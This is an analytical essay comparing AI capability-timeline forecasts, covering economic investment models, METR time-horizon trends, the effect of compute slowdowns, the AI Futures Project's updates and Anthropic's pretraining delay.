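Epoch AI called the immediate jump in investment "unrealistic" when it launched GATE in March 2025. One reason is that GATE assumes AI can replace people at every task without extra equipment, although much physical work would need robots. Potlogea and Ho also considered whether companies invest less because they can't capture all the benefits of their research, but adding this to the model barely changed the initial investment. Adding a 50 percent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 percent of tasks had a larger effect, and together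 the two changes cut the investment from 24 to about 15 percent of world output. That is still more than 15 times the share that went to AI in 2026.

Potlogea and Ho could not explain the rest. Investors may fear regulation or taxes, or they may see flaws in GATE that its developers have missed. Potlogea and Ho still treat the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harm AI might do. The inference seems weak because the recommendation depends on the planner knowing that full automation is possible, and investors don't know that.

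In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin object that GATE assumes the link between compute and automation without justifying it. The same objection applies to Davidson's framework, which relies on a similar link. Benzell and Fradkin also put the chance of GATE's default forecast of 23 percent world economic growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Epoch AI doesn't present GATE's results as its own forecasts, and it warns in its guide to the model that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns. In its 2025 impact report, Epoch AI still listed calibrating GATE with real-world data as future work.

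### The assumption that decides the effect of early spending

The two models share the idea of a capability gap measured in effective compute, but they represent investment very differently:

| | Davidson's framework | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What sets spending? | Fixed growth rates, which rise at wake-up | A planner who weighs future benefits against consumption now |
| Can spending be reversed? | It never falls | The planner can stop buying, but can't recover the money |
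| How does uncertainty enter? | Through thousands of simulations with different settings; nobody in them learns | Only through an optional add-on, in which the planner learns |
| Does building take time? | New hardware designs take time to reach production; finished AI goes to work at once | There is no fixed delay, but fast expansion costs more |
| What does heavy early spending do? | Uses up room to raise the largest run's share of chips | Makes the next expansion cheaper |

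Whether a modest early system slows later scaling depends mainly on what limits spending afterwards. In Davidson's simple calculation, the limit is a cap on the share of chips. Without that cap, a gap of 10,000 would take 5.7 years to cross however much developers had already spent. GATE has no such cap, and its planner can invest any share of the world's output. If GATE did have a low ceiling on investment, cheaper expansion would help the planner much less, and heavy early spending could slow later scaling in GATE too.

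Real spending fits neither model well. It has grown much faster than Davidson's rule allows, so his framework probably overestimates how long spending can keep growing. It is also a tiny fraction of what GATE's planner would choose, so there is evidently some limit well below the world's ability to pay. That limit depends on what investors believe about the next system, and a disappointing result can change their minds.

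### An investor who gives up

Neither model includes an investor who learns from a disappointing result and stops. Davidson's wake-up happens once and can't be undone. GATE comes closer with an optional add-on, in which the planner starts with several possible curves for how automation rises with compute. The curves match at first, but some level off before full automation. When AI passes the level where a curve would have flattened, the planner rules out that curve and becomes more confident.

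The planner in GATE's add-on allows for a plateau, which is why uncertainty reduces early investment. But the true curve always leads to full automation, so the planner only receives favorable evidence. GATE can therefore represent caution before the evidence arrives, but it can't represent a collapse in confidence afterwards.

A simple example shows what this leaves out. Suppose investors think it equally likely that a method leads to full automation and that it stalls at 30 percent of tasks. A new system with ten times the compute does no better than the last. The investors would expect this result 70 percent of the time if the method had stalled, and 10 percent of the time if it hadn't but something went wrong in training. The chance of full automation falls from 50 percent to

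0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5 percent

If success would be worth $1 trillion to funders and a stalled method would be worth nothing, the most they would pay for another attempt falls from $500 billion to $125 billion. That is less than the $140 billion that Nesov projects a leading system will cost in 2028, so they might not pay even to repeat an attempt at the same scale.

Davidson's simple calculation gives a rough idea of the delay. If the largest run's share of chips has no room to rise, and investors also stop increasing the world's spending on compute, effective compute grows about twofold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Closing a 10,000-fold gap then takes more than 13 years instead of 10. This assumes research budgets keep growing, but investors who had lost confidence would probably cut those too, which would slow the search for a better method.

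## Forecasts of capability if compute growth slows

A spending ceiling, long construction times or a loss of investor confidence could slow the growth of compute. Several forecasters have tried to estimate how much this would slow capability gains. Most measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In METR's figures for 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

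### A model in which compute drives everything

Compute grew steadily over those years too. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model that links the two trends. It starts from the assumption that the time horizon, H, depends on effective compute, A × C. Given the rest of the model, H and compute can both grow at constant rates only if the relationship is a power law:

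H ∝ (A × C)<sup>γ</sup>

Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, so ten times the effective compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long.

Algorithms improve because researchers run experiments, and the experiments need compute. After a short adjustment, A grows r times as fast as the compute for experiments, where r is the same measure of returns to research that Davidson uses. An estimate for OpenAI puts r at about 0.95. If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, then

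growth of H = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

where "growth" means the continuous growth rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. With these estimates, ten times the R&D compute makes the horizon 7.7 times as long. The larger training run contributes a factor of 2.8, and the better algorithms that come from more experiments contribute 2.7.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the power law on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ in size but hardly in training method. A single slope explained 91 percent of the variation within the families over about four orders of magnitude of compute, and 95 percent after correcting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. This supports the power law only modestly, because the horizon flattened slightly for the largest models and most of the horizons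 were estimated from other benchmarks.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending plans

For their main scenario, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. On these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that the slower rate of 2029–2030 then continues. Compared with a simple extension of the old trend, the milestones arrive this much later:

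| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks, 50% reliability, with diminishing returns to compute | 7 years |

The harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. The last row replaces the power law with a curve that bends downwards, which the data from Llama and Qwen weakly support. A little curvature adds five years, so the forecast depends as much on the shape of the curve as on OpenAI's budget.

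The model treats compute as the only input to algorithmic research, so it rules out acceleration from software alone, even from adding a million AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the model to hold only while compute is the main bottleneck. When they add human researchers in an appendix, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

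That check assumes that research staff grow 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's have. If compute growth fell by half, from 3.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.5-fold a year to compensate, according to the appendix's formula. No company can hire that fast, but the useful research labour that AI provides might well grow at that rate.

### METR's measurements in November 2026

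A year later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold under the old trend. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. At the old rate, the longest horizon would have grown from about an hour in March 2025 to only about 7 hours by November 2026.

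Even forecasters who allowed for some acceleration struggled to predict the pace of progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that this looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

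Compute growth has not slowed, with the world's AI compute still growing about 3.3-fold a year, so these results don't test the model's main prediction. The results do test the idea that horizon and compute keep a fixed relationship. For the old ratio to hold, R&D compute would also have had to grow about tenfold a year. But OpenAI's compute stock grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Anthropic's spending on compute grew at a similar pace. Anthropic's R&D spending rose faster in early 2026, but too late to explain an acceleration that began in 2024.

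So the measurements refute the model's inputs and also undermine its assumption of a constant ratio between horizon growth and compute growth. That ratio seems to have nearly doubled, which casts doubt on the model's dates too. The measurements don't show whether progress would slow if compute growth did. The table shows what the higher ratio would mean if compute growth fell immediately to 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which hardware improves when spending is flat. It starts from a horizon of 27 hours and counts a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000.

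| Assumption | Doubling time | Years to one-month tasks | Years to one-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of November 2026 continues | 3.6 months | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Return to the pace of 2019–2025 | 7 months | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Compute growth falls, new ratio holds | 13 months | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Compute growth falls, old ratio returns | 25 months | 5.4 | 12.8 |

Whether the new ratio lasts depends on its cause. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributed the faster growth to RL and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took a sizable share of compute. The slowdown had not come by November. The ratio could rise further if the faster growth is now due to AI researchers, which METR thinks is largely the case at Anthropic.

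### How well time horizons measure progress

The doubling time of METR's time horizon is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the times humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would shift a forecast by about four months at the current pace, but by two and a half years if the horizon's growth slowed to 1.4-fold a year.

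Long tasks are also scarce. METR (2026) revised its test suite in January, increasing the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in a suite of 228. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon still ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

How hard it is to multiply the time horizon by a given amount depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 AI systems and found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This is a problem for a power law fitted to the whole period, because some of the early growth was easy to achieve. It can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed the easy range by then.

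A more serious doubt is whether horizons measured on test tasks carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, the benchmark-based estimate at 80 percent reliability was 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown much more slowly since June than expected from the benchmark trend.

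Some of the gap may come from real requests that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If a fifth of requests were impossible, no model could reach 80 percent reliability at any task length. Impossible requests would affect the level more than the trend, unless people gave better models more of them. Naam's slower growth rate is therefore harder to dismiss than the factor of 133, although it covers only a few months.

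METR's newer tests suggest a similar weakness. METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a lack of this kind of judgement is what limits research, coding time horizons could keep growing rapidly for some time without bringing human-level AI much closer.

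### The AI Futures Project's model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published a model that includes research done by AI systems, which Whitfill and colleagues left out. The model estimates how much effective compute a milestone requires, then simulates when developers will reach that amount. One milestone is the "automated coder", reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

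The original version used time horizons to set this requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this was a weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added two alternatives, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

Slower compute growth is a direct input to the model, but AI labour can offset its effect. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in both training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow progress if nothing else changed. If compute growth dropped from 3.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic improvement would have to rise from 3-fold to 7.1-fold a year to compensate, a continuous growth rate 1.8 times as high. This would have to happen while compute for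 experiments was also growing more slowly.

The group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In February 2026 it found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Time horizons had grown faster than he expected, and Opus 4.6 led him to conclude that an automated coder needed a horizon of one year, at 80 percent reliability, instead of three.

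The largest change in forecasts followed METR's study of Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. The update estimates a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

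Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures for Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (progress is 1.9 times its old rate, and 80 percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7). Even their most aggressive forecast from August gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large effect by November. When they kept only the simulations that matched this speed-up, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations, most of which leave out further acceleration, ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028.

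Such a sharp change after one report is a reason for caution, particularly as the model had not predicted the report's findings. Tadepalli's correction is another reason. If only about 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI labour, the speed-up is 1.4-fold instead of 1.7-fold, and the rest of the acceleration depends on Anthropic's purchases of research compute. A compute slowdown would then affect the forecast more than it appears.

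The slowdown in compute growth that Nesov expects after 2028 would come too late to affect the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Most of the chips needed for that researcher are already in use or on order. If it doesn't arrive in 2027, slower compute growth will begin to affect each further year of the forecast.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's announcement that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve security and alignment. The reasons were not financial. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

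The AI Futures Project's model suggests a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7 percent of its length. He thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The delay has a small effect because Anthropic's research continues. Better methods and more chips become available during the delay, so a run that starts in January can be better than a November run would have been. At the growth rates used above, six weeks adds about 30 percent to the effective compute of a run of the same length. Anthropic mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during those weeks, and they still have the previous model.

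Repeated delays add up because each late model makes the next one later too. Anthropic has also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it kept this up throughout the transition, Lifland estimates, the superhuman researcher would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days.

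A failed training run resembles a postponed one in some ways. A developer that still has its staff, chips and previous model can keep improving its methods, and might lose only days or weeks of progress, plus the wasted compute. But Anthropic kept using compute for research during its delay, so the estimate of 2 to 3 days doesn't show that compute is unimportant. Lifland favours capping companies' AI research compute to slow progress. If a disappointing run led investors to cut off a developer's chips, the effect would be more like that of a cap than that of Anthropic's delay.

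The estimate also covers only the pretraining run. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley notes that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which could slow the company more than the late start does. Even a long delay at one developer slows the field only until a rival catches up. Amodei says that would take American companies a few months at most and Chinese companies 6 to 12 months.

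### Forecasts for the middle of the century

Many informed people still expect human-level AI to take decades. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. Without this assumption, the medians would be later, because some forecasters think it may take longer or never happen.

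The word "every" makes this a demanding standard. If there were 300 such occupations, and AI had an independent 99 percent chance of having passed the test in each, it would have only a 5 percent chance of having passed in all 300. The chances are actually closely related, since a better model helps in many jobs at once, but a few occupations that depend on personal trust or scarce data could still delay the date by years.

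The panel answered before METR's November reports and most of the mathematical results of late 2026, so some members would probably give earlier dates now. The long forecasts still have some value because they allow for obstacles that a short extrapolation leaves out, such as weak judgement on open-ended tasks. Naam's data also suggest that performance at work can lag far behind performance on benchmarks.

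### Where the forecasts disagree

The forecasts span more than twenty years, and they date different things:

| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 3.6-month doubling, extended | One-month software tasks, 50% reliability | About September 2027 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, past compute growth | The same | 2029 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, slower compute growth | The same | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
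| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Automation of all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |

The two forecasts use the same model and milestone and differ only in OpenAI's assumed spending, so the four-year gap between 2029 and 2033 is due to compute. This disagreement should be the easiest to settle, because outsiders can watch data centres being built and read the developers' financial accounts.

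Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project both expect compute growth to slow, but they disagree mainly about algorithms. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, while in the AI Futures Project's model, AI researchers can speed up algorithmic progress enough to compensate. Davidson's view is in between. METR's report persuaded him that full automation of AI research is much closer, but it changed his mind less about what would happen after that if compute were fixed.

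Definitions matter most when a forecast concerns a narrow skill. A model that completes half of all month-long software tasks could still fail at most other work, so the dates forecast for that milestone are not dates for human-level AI. A superhuman AI researcher might be similarly limited, but it could considerably shorten the time until human-level AI.

The AI Futures Project's and the panel's forecasts for white-collar work are about two decades apart, and definitions can't explain the gap because the milestones are similar. The AI Futures Project's milestone is AI that is better than the top experts at virtually all tasks, which is a higher standard than the panel's in most jobs but allows a few more exceptions. The two groups probably disagree about how much AI can speed up its own development and whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. More compute would help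 with both, but knowing exactly how much the world will buy by 2035 wouldn't settle the disagreement.
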